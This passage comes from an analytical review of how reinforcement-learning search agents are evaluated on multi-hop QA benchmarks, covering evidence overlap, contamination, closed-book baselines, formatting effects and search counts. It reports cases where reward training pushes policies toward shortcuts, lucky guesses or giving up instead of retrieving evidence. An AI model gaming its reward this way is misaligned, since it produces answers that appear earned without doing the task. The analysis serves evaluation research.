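Test questions that don't appear in the training set can still rely on evidence that does. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, generated multi-hop questions from Wikidata relations and Wikipedia passages. They used 14,000 for training and set aside 1,200 to study how much evidence their policies retrieved. No question appeared in both sets. But for 225 of the 1,200, all of the annotated evidence also occurred in the training set, and for another 282 some of it did. In total, 507 questions had at least some evidence seen in training and 693 had none. The overlap was larger when counted by answer entity, at 606 questions.

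Huang and colleagues compared a policy trained on answer scores alone with one whose training also gave credit to searches that found new evidence. Average evidence coverage was 27.5% for the first policy and 32.0% for the second. They report these averages over all 1,200 questions and give no separate scores for the 507 and the 693, so it's impossible to tell whether the improvement holds on unseen evidence. Both policies trained on the same questions, so the overlap probably helped both. But only the second received credit for retrieving the annotated passages, which could have made it better at finding those passages again. If the whole difference of 4.46 points came from the 507 questions, coverage on them would have risen by

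4.46 × 1,200 / 507 = 10.6 points,

which is not implausible. Huang and colleagues themselves say that the shared evidence limits the set's value for measuring generalisation. They also test on the usual seven benchmarks, but report no overlap check between those benchmarks and their training questions.

*Association ≠ Similarity* (Dury, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether familiar passages would help a search policy much. In HotpotQA, 61.7% of the validation passages also appear in the training data, but only 18.0% of the pairs of passages needed for validation questions are repeats of training pairs. Dury trained a small network to recognise which passages belong together, used it to reorder search results, and measured recall, the share of the needed passages that reach the top five.

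| Reordering of the search results | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 38.7% |
| Network trained on pairs that include the evaluation pairs | 91.6% | 48.8% |
| Network trained only on training-set pairs | 83.2% | 31.0% |

Dury's network helped a lot when its training data included the passage pairs it needed. Without those pairs, it made no significant difference on HotpotQA, even though most of the individual passages had appeared in training, and it hurt performance on MuSiQue. An overlap check should therefore look for repeated pairs of passages as well as repeated single passages. The experiment doesn't show that a search policy would learn such pairs, because the network was trained on them directly.

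### How to audit the overlap

An audit for a MuSiQue-trained policy would need the following steps:

1. **List the training hops.** MuSiQue records the single-hop questions behind each multi-hop question, along with their answers and supporting paragraphs. The hop counts of the training questions add up to 14,376 × 2 + 4,387 × 3 + 1,175 × 4 = 46,613 hops, though the same hop can occur in several questions.

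2. **Look for repeated questions.** Each test question has to be compared with the hops as well as with the full training questions, since a Natural Questions entry would hardly resemble the three-hop question that contains it. After removing differences in case and punctuation, the auditor looks for identical and then for similar wording. One measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in both together. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) reports a check of this kind on 2,586 test questions, with thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, and found no near-duplicates.

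3. **Read the questions that share an answer.** Word counts miss many paraphrases. The two questions about *A Goofy Movie* share seven of nine words and score 0.78, so the stricter threshold would miss them. Another pair found by Lewis and colleagues asks where the cones, or cone cells, are located in the eye. It scores 0.67, and both thresholds would miss it. Their method of listing training questions with similar answers and having people read them is slower but finds such pairs. For MuSiQue, the lists should include the bridge entities as well as the final answers.

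4. **Compare the passages.** This should cover both the annotated paragraphs and the passages the policy actually retrieved during training, which means keeping the training rollouts. For copied or lightly edited text, *BRIEF-Pro* (2025) offers a simple measure: the share of a test passage's five-word sequences that also occur in a training passage. It takes the highest value for each test example and reports the average, which was below 0.1 on all its test sets. An average can hide a problem, however. A value of 0.05 could mean a few stock phrases everywhere, or complete copies of one test example in twenty. The audit should report how many examples have high values.

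5. **Count the relations.** This means single relations and ordered pairs, as described above for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

6. **Score the groups separately.** Both the untrained baseline and the trained policy should be scored on the questions with overlap and on those without. The gains matter more than the scores, because the questions without overlap may be harder for any model.

If s is the share of test questions with overlap, the amount that overlap adds to the overall gain is roughly

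s × (gain with overlap − gain without overlap).

If 10% of a benchmark's questions overlap with the training set, and the policy gains 35 points on those and 25 on the rest, the overall gain is 26 points, of which overlap adds one. This estimate assumes that the two groups of questions would have improved equally without the overlap, so it works best when the auditor matches them on number of hops and on the untrained model's score.

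### How many facts can 20,000 questions teach?

Without separate scores of this kind, we can only estimate the effect of overlap indirectly, but there is a good argument that it is small. In the longest runs of Jayadas and colleagues, the policy saw each MuSiQue question about once and attempted it five times. An exact-match reward only marks each attempt right or wrong, so five attempts provide at most five bits of information about the answer, which is barely enough to identify one letter of the alphabet.

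The argument is sound for facts learned from the scores, but a policy can also learn facts from retrieved text. As in the Curious rollout, it may restate a retrieved fact in its own reasoning, and a good score then reinforces that restatement. A hop that occurs in several questions is reinforced several times, and ReSearch went through the whole training set twice. So training could teach some facts. Asking the model MuSiQue's training hops without a search tool, before and after training, would test this directly.

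Even if the policy remembered every hop, there is a limit to how much this could help on Natural Questions. Suppose MuSiQue's training questions contain 5,000 different entries from the Natural Questions training set, a number chosen only for illustration. That is 6.3% of the 79,168. Lewis and colleagues found that 32.5% of test questions have paraphrases in the training set, with an average of 2.8 each. If the 5,000 were a random selection, at most

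0.325 × 2.8 × 0.063 = 5.7%

of the test questions would have a paraphrase among MuSiQue's hops. If training turned every one of these from wrong to right, the Natural Questions score would rise by less than six points and the seven-benchmark average by less than one. The average in the best run of Jayadas and colleagues rose by 26 points.

The overlap would be larger if MuSiQue also used the Natural Questions development set. But even without Natural Questions, that run's average gain on the other five unseen benchmarks is at least 0.25, by the same kind of lower bound as before. Shared facts could explain that gain only if they were common in all five, including in Bamboogle's hand-written questions.

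Shared facts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement over an untrained model, although they could easily matter when two trained policies differ by only a point or two. Shared relations could explain more of the improvement. A policy can learn a routine, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace, without remembering any particular fact, and 20,000 questions offer plenty of practice. If most 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need only routines that a policy can learn from MuSiQue, a high score on that benchmark is evidence of transfer to new facts but not to new ways of linking them.

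## Can a policy score well without retrieving the evidence?

A policy's underlying model may have learned many of a benchmark's facts from web text before it was trained to search. The policy may also be able to answer some questions without all the facts they are supposed to require. In both cases, a correct answer is weaker evidence of good searching than it looks.

### Skipping a hop

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. A model is meant to find out that Kurt Vonnegut wrote the book, then look up his best-known satirical novel. But the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can give the right title without finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A way of reaching the answer that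 skips any of the intended hops is called a shortcut.

A simple inequality shows when a shortcut pays off. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p if it has the answer to the previous hop, and with probability r if it doesn't. If the hops are independent, the model completes all k of them with probability at most p^k. If it goes straight to the last hop, it can succeed with probability r, whatever k is. A dataset therefore favours honest reasoning only if r < p^k. Here is an example with p = 0.8 and r = 0.45:

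| Hops | All hops in order | Last hop only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The shortcut works more often on the four-hop questions. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the policy takes the shortcut or retrieves the evidence, so reinforcement learning would push a policy towards the shortcut on these questions.

The inequality also suggests a way to look for shortcuts, because a model that works through every hop should score lower on questions with more hops. Trivedi and colleagues built one model that splits a MuSiQue question into hops and answers them in turn. Its F1 was 57.9% on two-hop questions, 47.9% on three-hop questions and 28.1% on four-hop questions, which is roughly what p = 0.76 would give (58%, 44% and 33%). Another model, which read all the paragraphs at once and answered directly, scored about 42% regardless of the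 number of hops. This is the pattern one would expect if it used shortcuts, though it doesn't prove that it did.

### Shortcuts in the original reading tests

Trivedi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 questions from each dataset and withheld part of the input to measure how well the models could score using shortcuts. They also calculated a score for disconnected reasoning, which estimates how well a strong model can do without connecting the supporting facts. The table shows answer F1 in per cent.

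| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| The paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Human score, for comparison | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model that never saw the question still scored 50.1%. Shortcuts worked much less well on MuSiQue, but the one-paragraph model still reached nearly two thirds of the best full model's score of 49.8%. When Trivedi and colleagues reapplied their filter to the finished validation set, about a fifth of the last hops failed it.

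These measurements are from 2021 and cover models that had only 10 or 20 paragraphs to choose from, so they don't show how often a search policy takes shortcuts when searching 21 million passages. The Vonnegut shortcut, for example, would not work across all of Wikipedia, which describes many satirical novels. But open search allows other shortcuts. A single passage may state the whole chain, or the policy may find Vonnegut's name and recall the novel from its training.

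*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a search policy a shortcut. The policies were trained to search collections of articles about invented people, and some of the training questions narrowed down the people by their attributes. The policies learned to copy such a question into a single query, because a rare attribute was enough to bring up the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real benchmarks.

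### How much of the evidence do trained policies find?

Evidence coverage is the most direct check. Huang and colleagues report the average coverage of their two policies and, for their 1,200 generated questions, how often each policy found all of the evidence or none of it.

| Training reward | Average coverage | Questions with no evidence found | Questions with all evidence found | Searches per question |
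|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score alone | 27.5% | 616 (51%) | 142 (12%) | 2.45 |
| Answer score and credit for evidence | 32.0% | 551 (46%) | 167 (14%) | 2.55 |

Even the better policy retrieved all the evidence for only about one in seven of the generated questions. Yet the policy trained on answer scores alone averages 51.3% F1 on the usual seven benchmarks. The generated questions may well be harder than the benchmark questions, but a respectable benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy can retrieve all the evidence.

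Both policies had higher F1 on questions where they had found more of the evidence. At the same level of coverage, neither policy was consistently better, which suggests that the extra credit mainly helped the policy find evidence rather than use it. This conclusion is tentative because the questions at a given level of coverage weren't the same for both policies.

Low coverage doesn't always mean that a policy guessed. Huang and colleagues count a hop as covered only if the policy retrieves the annotated passages, but another passage may contain the same fact. One of their example questions is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The policy found that Naratheinkha reigned in those years and that Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty, but it didn't retrieve the annotated passage showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father, so its coverage was two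 thirds. It could have relied on memory for the missing link, or on the assumption that a king and his father belong to the same dynasty.

*Demystifying deep search* (2025) counts a policy's information as sufficient if the pages it visited, together with facts it can be shown to recall without searching, complete the chain. This is a sensible standard for a useful assistant, which has no reason to look up what it can already recall. But a claim that the policy has learned to search requires separating the facts it retrieved from those it recalled.

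### Correct answers to questions without evidence

Wiki-18 lacks many of the documents that the questions depend on, so it provides an accidental test of whether a policy can score well without them. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the annotated documents of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with Wiki-18 and found 295,331 missing. The annotated evidence was unavailable for 3,321 (37%) of the 9,000 training questions they had drawn from the three datasets.

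These questions can affect training, and so could harm it, even if the policy can't find the evidence. A question contributes no gradient only when all its rollouts get the same reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the Search-R1 method, it answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly in at least one of eight rollouts. Of those, it answered 831 correctly in all eight. The other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, had both correct and incorrect rollouts, so they did affect training. With three other methods, between 698 and 890 questions had such mixed results.

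Zhao and colleagues attribute these answers mainly to parametric memory. Memory is probably the main reason for the 831, but the 1,697 are harder to interpret. Some HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions have only two possible answers, such as yes and no. A policy that guesses at random on such a question has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of being right at least once in eight attempts, but only a 0.4% chance of being right every time. Some of the missing facts may also appear in other Wikipedia passages.

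Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents to the collection and retrained all four methods. These were Search-R1, Tree-GRPO, GiGPO (which compares individual steps from different rollouts) and IGPO (which rewards a search for making the correct answer more probable). The table shows average EM in per cent over 4,125 questions from five benchmarks.

| Method | Trained and tested on repaired corpus | Trained on Wiki-18, tested on repaired corpus | Trained on repaired corpus, tested on Wiki-18 | Trained and tested on Wiki-18 |
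|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 36.4 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

Training on the repaired corpus raised EM by 2 to 6 points when the policies also searched the repaired corpus at test time. When they searched Wiki-18, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.1. Search-R1 ranked first with the repaired corpus but third with Wiki-18, where only about one point separated the best method from the worst.

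Zhao and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the 3,321 questions. The choice of training corpus now changed scores by at most about one point. With the repaired corpus, every method also scored at least 1.4 points higher than it had after training on all 9,000 questions with Wiki-18, so removing more than a third of the training data helped. Most likely, training on the questions with mixed results rewarded lucky guesses and recall, and so taught the policies something other than searching.

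The same experiments also give good evidence that trained policies rely on what they retrieve. The Search-R1 policy trained on Wiki-18 scored 43.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA when it searched Wiki-18 and 60.8% when it searched the repaired corpus. The policy was the same in both tests, so the extra 17 points must have come from documents it could now find. It also gained 6.5 points on HotpotQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue. Its score barely changed on Bamboogle, whose documents were not part of the repair.

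ReSearch and the other MuSiQue-trained policies that searched Wiki-18 may have had the same problem. The extent of the problem is unclear because Zhao and colleagues don't break down the 3,321 questions by dataset.

### What a closed-book baseline rules out

The usual control for memory is a closed-book baseline, in which the untrained model answers without a search tool. *ReSeek* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) reports closed-book scores for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of 3.1% on MuSiQue, 12.0% on Bamboogle, 18.3% on HotpotQA and 25.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Answers the model could already give from memory would therefore explain at most about 3 of the 22 points it scored on MuSiQue after ReSearch training, but up to 25 of its 48 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

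This rules out the simplest version of the memory explanation, in which the model knew nearly all the answers before training and could state them when asked, but several other versions remain possible.

A policy can score well without retrieving all the evidence if the model can supply part of the chain from memory. Suppose the model recalls any given fact with probability 0.4, so that it answers 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of two-hop questions without searching. Now give it a search tool that always finds the first fact and never the second. Its score rises to 40%. The improvement comes from searching, but the policy still relies on memory for the second fact.

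Reinforcement learning may also make a model better at recalling what it knows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports better recall on single-hop questions, even when the model has to answer without reasoning first. A baseline measured before training would not include these gains. A better control would be to remove the trained policy's search tool, or have the tool return unrelated passages, and see which questions the policy still answers correctly.

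Closed-book scores also depend on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the model to reason before answering, its closed-book score fell from 25.0% to 11.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but rose from 12.0% to 23.2% on Bamboogle. A score from a single prompt can therefore badly underestimate how many questions a model can answer without retrieval.

Larger models can often answer more questions without retrieval. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 36.7% of 3,869 benchmark questions correctly without retrieval, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. The study used Qwen3-32B to write the final answers in its experiments, on the grounds that the model's correct answers depend on the evidence supplied. That claim is too strong, because the model answered nearly a fifth of the questions correctly with no evidence.

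### Benchmark questions in training data and on the web

A model can get a high closed-book score without having seen the benchmark, because it may have learned the same facts from Wikipedia. Contamination means more specifically that the benchmark's own questions or answers are in the model's training data.

In *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, Dammu (2026) searched for benchmark questions in C4, a large public collection of web text that stands in for the undisclosed training data of commercial models. Several tests for shared wording found matches for 9.4% of HotpotQA questions, including 5.0% for which the answer was also present. Dammu also searched the live web using each question as the query, and found matches for 7.2% of the questions, including 5.8% for which the answer was also present. The web matches that included an answer had an average rank of about 10 in the search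 results.

One of the leaked HotpotQA questions asks which member of the Hells Angels stabbed a concertgoer in 1969. The live search returned a research paper about training search policies, and the paper contains both the question and its answer.

Dammu calls these rates lower bounds, because the tests miss paraphrases and cover only part of the web. But the rates can also be too high, because the tests can count legitimate evidence as contamination. One of Dammu's examples of contamination is an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on the Anglo-Zanzibar War, which matched a question about the shortest war in history and is the kind of source a search policy should find.

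Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, used a narrower definition. They counted only copies of the benchmark that three commercial search agents retrieved from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, and about 1% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, which changes the overall score by about half a point at most if 3.4% of questions are affected. Neither benchmark is one of the usual seven.

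Leaks of this kind shouldn't affect policies that search only Wiki-18, which contains encyclopedia articles and no benchmark files. They would matter in a transfer test on the live web. The model's original training data could be contaminated in either setting, but this would affect the model both before and after reinforcement learning, so it can explain an improvement only if training makes the policy better at using what it memorised.

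*ConvMem* (2026) describes a model that may have answered correctly without using the document it was given. The model, trained by reinforcement learning to read long documents, was asked which of two filmmakers was known for animation. The document named Lev Yilmaz, but the model answered "Levni Yilmaz", which matched the dataset's reference answer. *ConvMem* treats "Levni" as a typing error that the model had memorised. But it may be a longer form of the filmmaker's name, which the model could have learned anywhere. The answer probably came from memory either way, but this is a single case.

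### Altered and invented facts

If a benchmark changes the facts, answering from memory should stop working. Goel and colleagues tested their MuSiQue-trained policies on CofCA, a multi-hop benchmark with counterfactual content. The table shows EM and evidence coverage in per cent.

| System | EM on an average attempt | Correct at least once in eight attempts | Coverage on an average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
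| Untrained, no search | 5.7 | 28.8 | – |
| Untrained, with search | 6.8 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Search-R1 method | 18.4 | 40.1 | 38.2 |
| Goel and colleagues, no synthetic questions | 35.8 | 52.1 | 46.4 |
| Goel and colleagues, with synthetic questions | 45.5 | 60.5 | 49.7 |

Training without synthetic questions raised EM on CofCA by 29 points, almost as much as the 30 points on MuSiQue itself. If the improvement depended mainly on remembered facts, it should have been much smaller on CofCA.

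However, CofCA does not seem to fully exclude memory and guessing. With no search tool, the untrained model answered 28.8% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, compared with 22.0% for HotpotQA, which uses real facts. Many CofCA answers must therefore be easy to guess, or the same as in reality. Scores on CofCA also rise with the number of hops. Over eight attempts, the policy trained without synthetic questions answered 43.7% of two-hop, 55.8% of three-hop and 57.0% of four-hop questions. On MuSiQue, its scores fell from 53.8% to 33.7% as the number of hops increased. Either the longer CofCA questions have easier hops, or the policy can answer them without completing every hop.

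Invented names are a stricter test. To build the FictionalHot benchmark, Li and colleagues took a tenth of the questions from the usual seven benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-5 replace the real people and things with fictional ones. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia articles about the fictional people and things, which Li and colleagues added to Wiki-18. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.1% closed-book, so memory was almost useless. But with a single retrieval it still scored only 1.2%, compared with 29.9% on HotpotQA, so FictionalHot must also be difficult for other reasons.

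*SynthWorlds* (2025) has two parallel sets of documents and questions, one about the real world and one with invented names. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets shows how much the model benefits from real-world knowledge.

Kabra and colleagues used both sets to test policies trained only in fictional worlds. These worlds are generated from simple rules and contain people linked by family ties and friendships. A typical question asks for the sister of the friend of someone's parent. The table shows F1 in per cent before and after training on about 55,000 such questions.

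| Model | Real world | Invented names | Advantage of the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 8.0 → −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 | 7.8 → 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 7.0 → 8.4 |

Every model improved on the questions with invented names, which it could not have answered from memory. Fictional training closed the gap between the two sets for the Qwen models but hardly changed it for the other two models, so Kabra and colleagues' conclusion that such training closes the gap holds only for the Qwen models.

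They also trained the models on the same number of real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the real-world advantage remained or grew. They attribute this to real questions letting a policy earn rewards from remembered facts, which fits what Zhao and colleagues saw in their training rollouts. Testing a MuSiQue-trained policy on the two SynthWorlds sets would show whether it has the same weakness.

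The policies trained on fiction improved on the familiar benchmarks too. When the 7-billion-parameter model searched the paragraphs that come with each benchmark, its F1 rose from 24.5% to 44.7% on MuSiQue, from 44.2% to 64.1% on HotpotQA and from 29.1% to 66.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. None of the facts it trained on were real, so it can't have learned the answers during this training. It could still have learned to finish its rollouts and put its answers in the expected form.

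## What does training change in the way a policy searches and answers?

A policy may learn how many searches are usually worthwhile or how to write better queries, as well as how to finish its rollouts and put its answers in the expected form. All of these habits can carry over from MuSiQue to other datasets, but they don't all show that the policy reasons with search. To do that, it must use what it has found to decide what to search for next and whether to keep searching.

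### Answering in the expected form

A better prompt can produce some of the same gains as training. Before training their 0.8-billion-parameter model, Jayadas and colleagues replaced a long default prompt with a minimal one, and the untrained model's EM rose 6.6-fold. They then tried 12 variants and chose a terse one, which raised EM by a further factor of about 1.7. The model itself had not changed, so the original prompt must have been preventing it from using much of its existing ability.

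Together, the two prompt changes multiplied EM by about 11, while training multiplied it by 3.8 in the best run. In absolute terms, training still added more. If the prompt tests used the same questions as the final evaluation, better prompts raised EM from about 0.008 to 0.092, and training then raised it to 0.352. Compared with the untrained model using the original prompt, the same final policy would have shown a 43-fold improvement. A gain over an untrained baseline is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also looked for a good prompt for the untrained model.

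The syntax of the search call also affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Search-R1 method, using either Hermes, a structured format that matches the model's original training, or Search-R1's pair of search markers. Average EM was 49.5% with Hermes and 42.4% with the markers. Hermes didn't help every combination of model and method, and a base model that couldn't reliably produce the structured text failed to train with it. Reinforcement learning evidently teaches a policy, in part, how to operate a particular interface, and studies normally keep that interface the same on every test benchmark.

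ReSearch's judged scores suggested that phrasing alone can't explain the gains, and Jayadas and colleagues found much the same with a lenient measure that accepts any answer containing the reference. With the F1 reward alone, this measure rose from 0.146 to 0.370 on average over three seeds, almost the same gain as EM, which rose from 0.092 to 0.305. However, a rollout without an answer scores zero on both measures, so lenient scoring can't show how much of the improvement came from producing an answer at all.

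Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, separated searching from answering more directly. They gave the documents retrieved by a trained 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 policy to an untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared its answers with the policy's own on six benchmarks. Under their lenient measure, an answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer or if a language model judges that it does.

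| Who wrote the answer | Exact match | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The trained policy | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| An untrained model, from the policy's documents | 17.3% | 54.0% |

The untrained model was right slightly more often, but its EM was 26 points lower. Training therefore changed the form of the policy's answers a good deal, but apparently did little to improve how it got them out of the documents. Comparing a trained policy with an untrained model by EM can greatly exaggerate the difference in how often they are right. This doesn't mean that 26 points of Search-R1's improvement were merely formatting, because a prompt that demanded short answers would also have raised the untrained model's EM.

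### Finishing before the budget runs out

A rollout that runs out of tokens scores zero, however good its searches were. Jayadas and colleagues limited each rollout to 8,192 tokens and 10 turns. At the start of training, 62–68% of rollouts hit the token limit. By the end, about 1% did under either F1 reward. In every run, the share of rollouts that hit the token limit rose and fell almost exactly with the share that had no valid answer.

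We can estimate how much this matters by writing EM as the share of rollouts that finish with an answer, multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. In the longest run with the F1 reward alone, about 28% of the training rollouts had a valid answer at the first step, and early EM was about 4.6%. By the end, about 99% had a valid answer, and EM had peaked at 21.9%. This gives

- early in training: 0.28 × 0.164 = 0.046
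- late in training: 0.99 × 0.221 = 0.219.

The finishing rate rose 3.5-fold, while accuracy among finished rollouts rose by only about a third. Most of the rise in EM on the training questions therefore seems to come from finishing more rollouts, though this split is approximate because the figures come from slightly different steps.

The rise isn't necessarily a formatting effect. Better searching can also lead to more finished rollouts, because a policy that can't find what it needs may keep searching until its tokens run out. In this run, the average number of searches fell from 6.6 to 3.4. The policy may have found the evidence sooner, or it may have learned to give up and guess, and we can't tell which from the finishing rate alone.

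Jayadas and colleagues also compared how often rollouts finished under each of their three rewards. The table pools three seeds and the four multi-hop benchmarks, for 67,569 rollouts per reward. A rollout counts as aborted if it uses up its turns or gives no readable answer.

| Training reward | Aborted rollouts | EM among completed rollouts with two searches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.8% | 38.6% |
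| F1 alone | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| F1 with floor | 5.0% | 34.1% |

The policies with the most aborted rollouts appear to give the best answers when they finish. Jayadas and colleagues therefore attribute the exact-match reward's weak results on these benchmarks to unfinished rollouts rather than worse answers. But each row covers a different selection of questions, and a policy can raise its accuracy among completed rollouts by failing to finish the hard questions.

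Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, which two policies both answer correctly 45% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which both would answer correctly 5% of the time if they finished them. One policy finishes only the easy questions and gets 36 right, so its accuracy among completed rollouts is 45%. The other finishes all 100 and gets 37 right, so its accuracy is eight points lower even though it does equally well on the easy questions and gets one more right overall. Comparing only rollouts with two searches adds to the problem, because each policy determines which questions get two searches.

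Another of their results suggests that the unfinished questions are harder. At one seed, the policy trained with the floor gave a valid answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the policy trained on F1 alone. If the additional answers had been as accurate as the rest, EM would have been about 3 points higher. It was only 0.9 points higher, which is well within the variation between seeds. A fairer comparison would use only questions that all the policies finished, and report separately how many each left unfinished.

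Training can also make a policy less likely to give an answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained Search-R1 policies with an F1 reward and saw the scores collapse. Accuracy among answered questions stayed fairly stable, but the policies increasingly gave no answer, which scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a rollout without an answer, and 0.1 for one without a search, prevented the collapse. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average EM over the seven benchmarks was 42.9% with the penalties and 39.1% without them. This difference of nearly four points is as large as many that studies attribute to better search methods.

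The limit on search turns during training can also affect when a policy learns to stop searching. Zhao and colleagues trained one Search-R1 policy with a limit of eight turns. It scored 44.3% with the same limit at test time and 21.0% with a limit of four. It normally made four searches per question, so it probably ran out of turns before answering. A policy trained with a limit of four averaged about 1.7 searches and scored the same whether it had four turns or 32. Most transfer tests keep the training limit, so they would not reveal this dependence.

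### Searching more or less often

A policy that reasons about what it still needs should search more on harder questions. *AutoSearch* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much more. In its experiment, an untrained 14-billion-parameter model made a fixed number of searches per question. One search was nearly enough for Natural Questions, while accuracy on Bamboogle's two-hop questions peaked at up to three searches and then fell.

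Some trained policies show no such difference. Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each of three algorithms, and every time it ended up making exactly one search per question on every benchmark, though its scores still rose. The table gives EM in per cent for the untrained model and for the policy trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained, one search per question |
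|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained on) | 4.7 | 31.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4.6 | 28.4 |
| MuSiQue | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Bamboogle | 1.6 | 14.1 |

The policy gained an average of 14 points on the three multi-hop benchmarks it had not trained on. It never searched a second time on a question, so it can't have used one search to plan the next. A model trained on the same questions without any search tool scored almost as well on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 26.8%. So gains without multi-step searching are not limited to 2WikiMultiHopQA, at least when the untrained model scores this low.

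Larger models usually vary their number of searches more with the type of question. In a set of 16 Search-R1-style policies, half trained on Natural Questions and half on HotpotQA, all eight 7-billion-parameter policies made 0.6 to 0.9 more searches on multi-hop benchmarks than on single-hop ones. Five of the eight 3-billion-parameter policies made one search whatever the question. Training on HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions added about 0.2 searches on every benchmark, including the single-hop ones, where an extra search is least useful. This looks more like a general increase in searching than an improvement in identifying which questions need more searches.

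The training algorithm can also affect whether a policy adjusts its number of searches to the question. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues found that PPO led to about two searches on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. GRPO led to 1.0 on single-hop and 1.8 on multi-hop questions, and REINFORCE to 1.0 and 1.7. However, the 7-billion-parameter PPO policies in the set of 16 did adjust, so PPO doesn't always produce a fixed count. The fixed count made little difference to accuracy, as all three algorithms scored between 34.8% and 35.5% on the multi-hop benchmarks.

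*IG-Search* (2026) reports one of the better examples of a policy adapting its number of searches to the question. Its policy, which is rewarded for the information each search adds, averaged 1.3 searches on single-hop questions and 2.4 on multi-hop ones, close to the *AutoSearch* yardstick. AutoRefine, a comparison method that rewards only whole rollouts, averaged 2.0 and 2.3. By the measure used in *IG-Search*, a second search added little on single-hop questions (0.24, compared with 1.18 for the first) but much more on multi-hop questions (0.68, compared with 0.91 for the first).

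This is evidence against the view that policies merely repeat a fixed routine. But single-hop and multi-hop questions also look different, so a policy could learn to search twice whenever a question contains a long chain of clauses. A stronger test would use one question and vary what the first search returns. If the first passage contains every fact needed to answer, a policy that decides based on the evidence should stop, while one that decides based on the number of clauses should search again.

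Changes in the search count during training are also hard to interpret, because a policy that searches less may be stopping too early or making fewer unnecessary searches. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of different queries per question fell during training for AutoRefine and ReSeek, and treats the fall as a sign of shallow searching. With its own method, the number rose to more than six. But the policies that Jayadas and colleagues trained with F1 rewards also searched less as training went on, and their scores more than tripled.

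### What happens when the retriever is broken?

Training with a broken retriever shows more clearly how the reward affects searching. One set of experiments trained 3-billion-parameter models with a retriever that returned either random passages or nothing. With random passages, all three policies stopped searching within about 150 steps. With empty results, some kept making about one search per question, while one policy trained with PPO on Natural Questions went from 1.1 searches per question to 3.2. An instruction-tuned model reached 4.5 before its training collapsed.

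The reward can explain this difference. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 10% after a search that returns random passages, because they mislead it. Rollouts without a search then earn more on average, so training makes searching less likely. If the search returns nothing, the model answers 20% correctly whether or not it searches. The reward has no penalty for searching, so training puts no consistent pressure on the model to stop.

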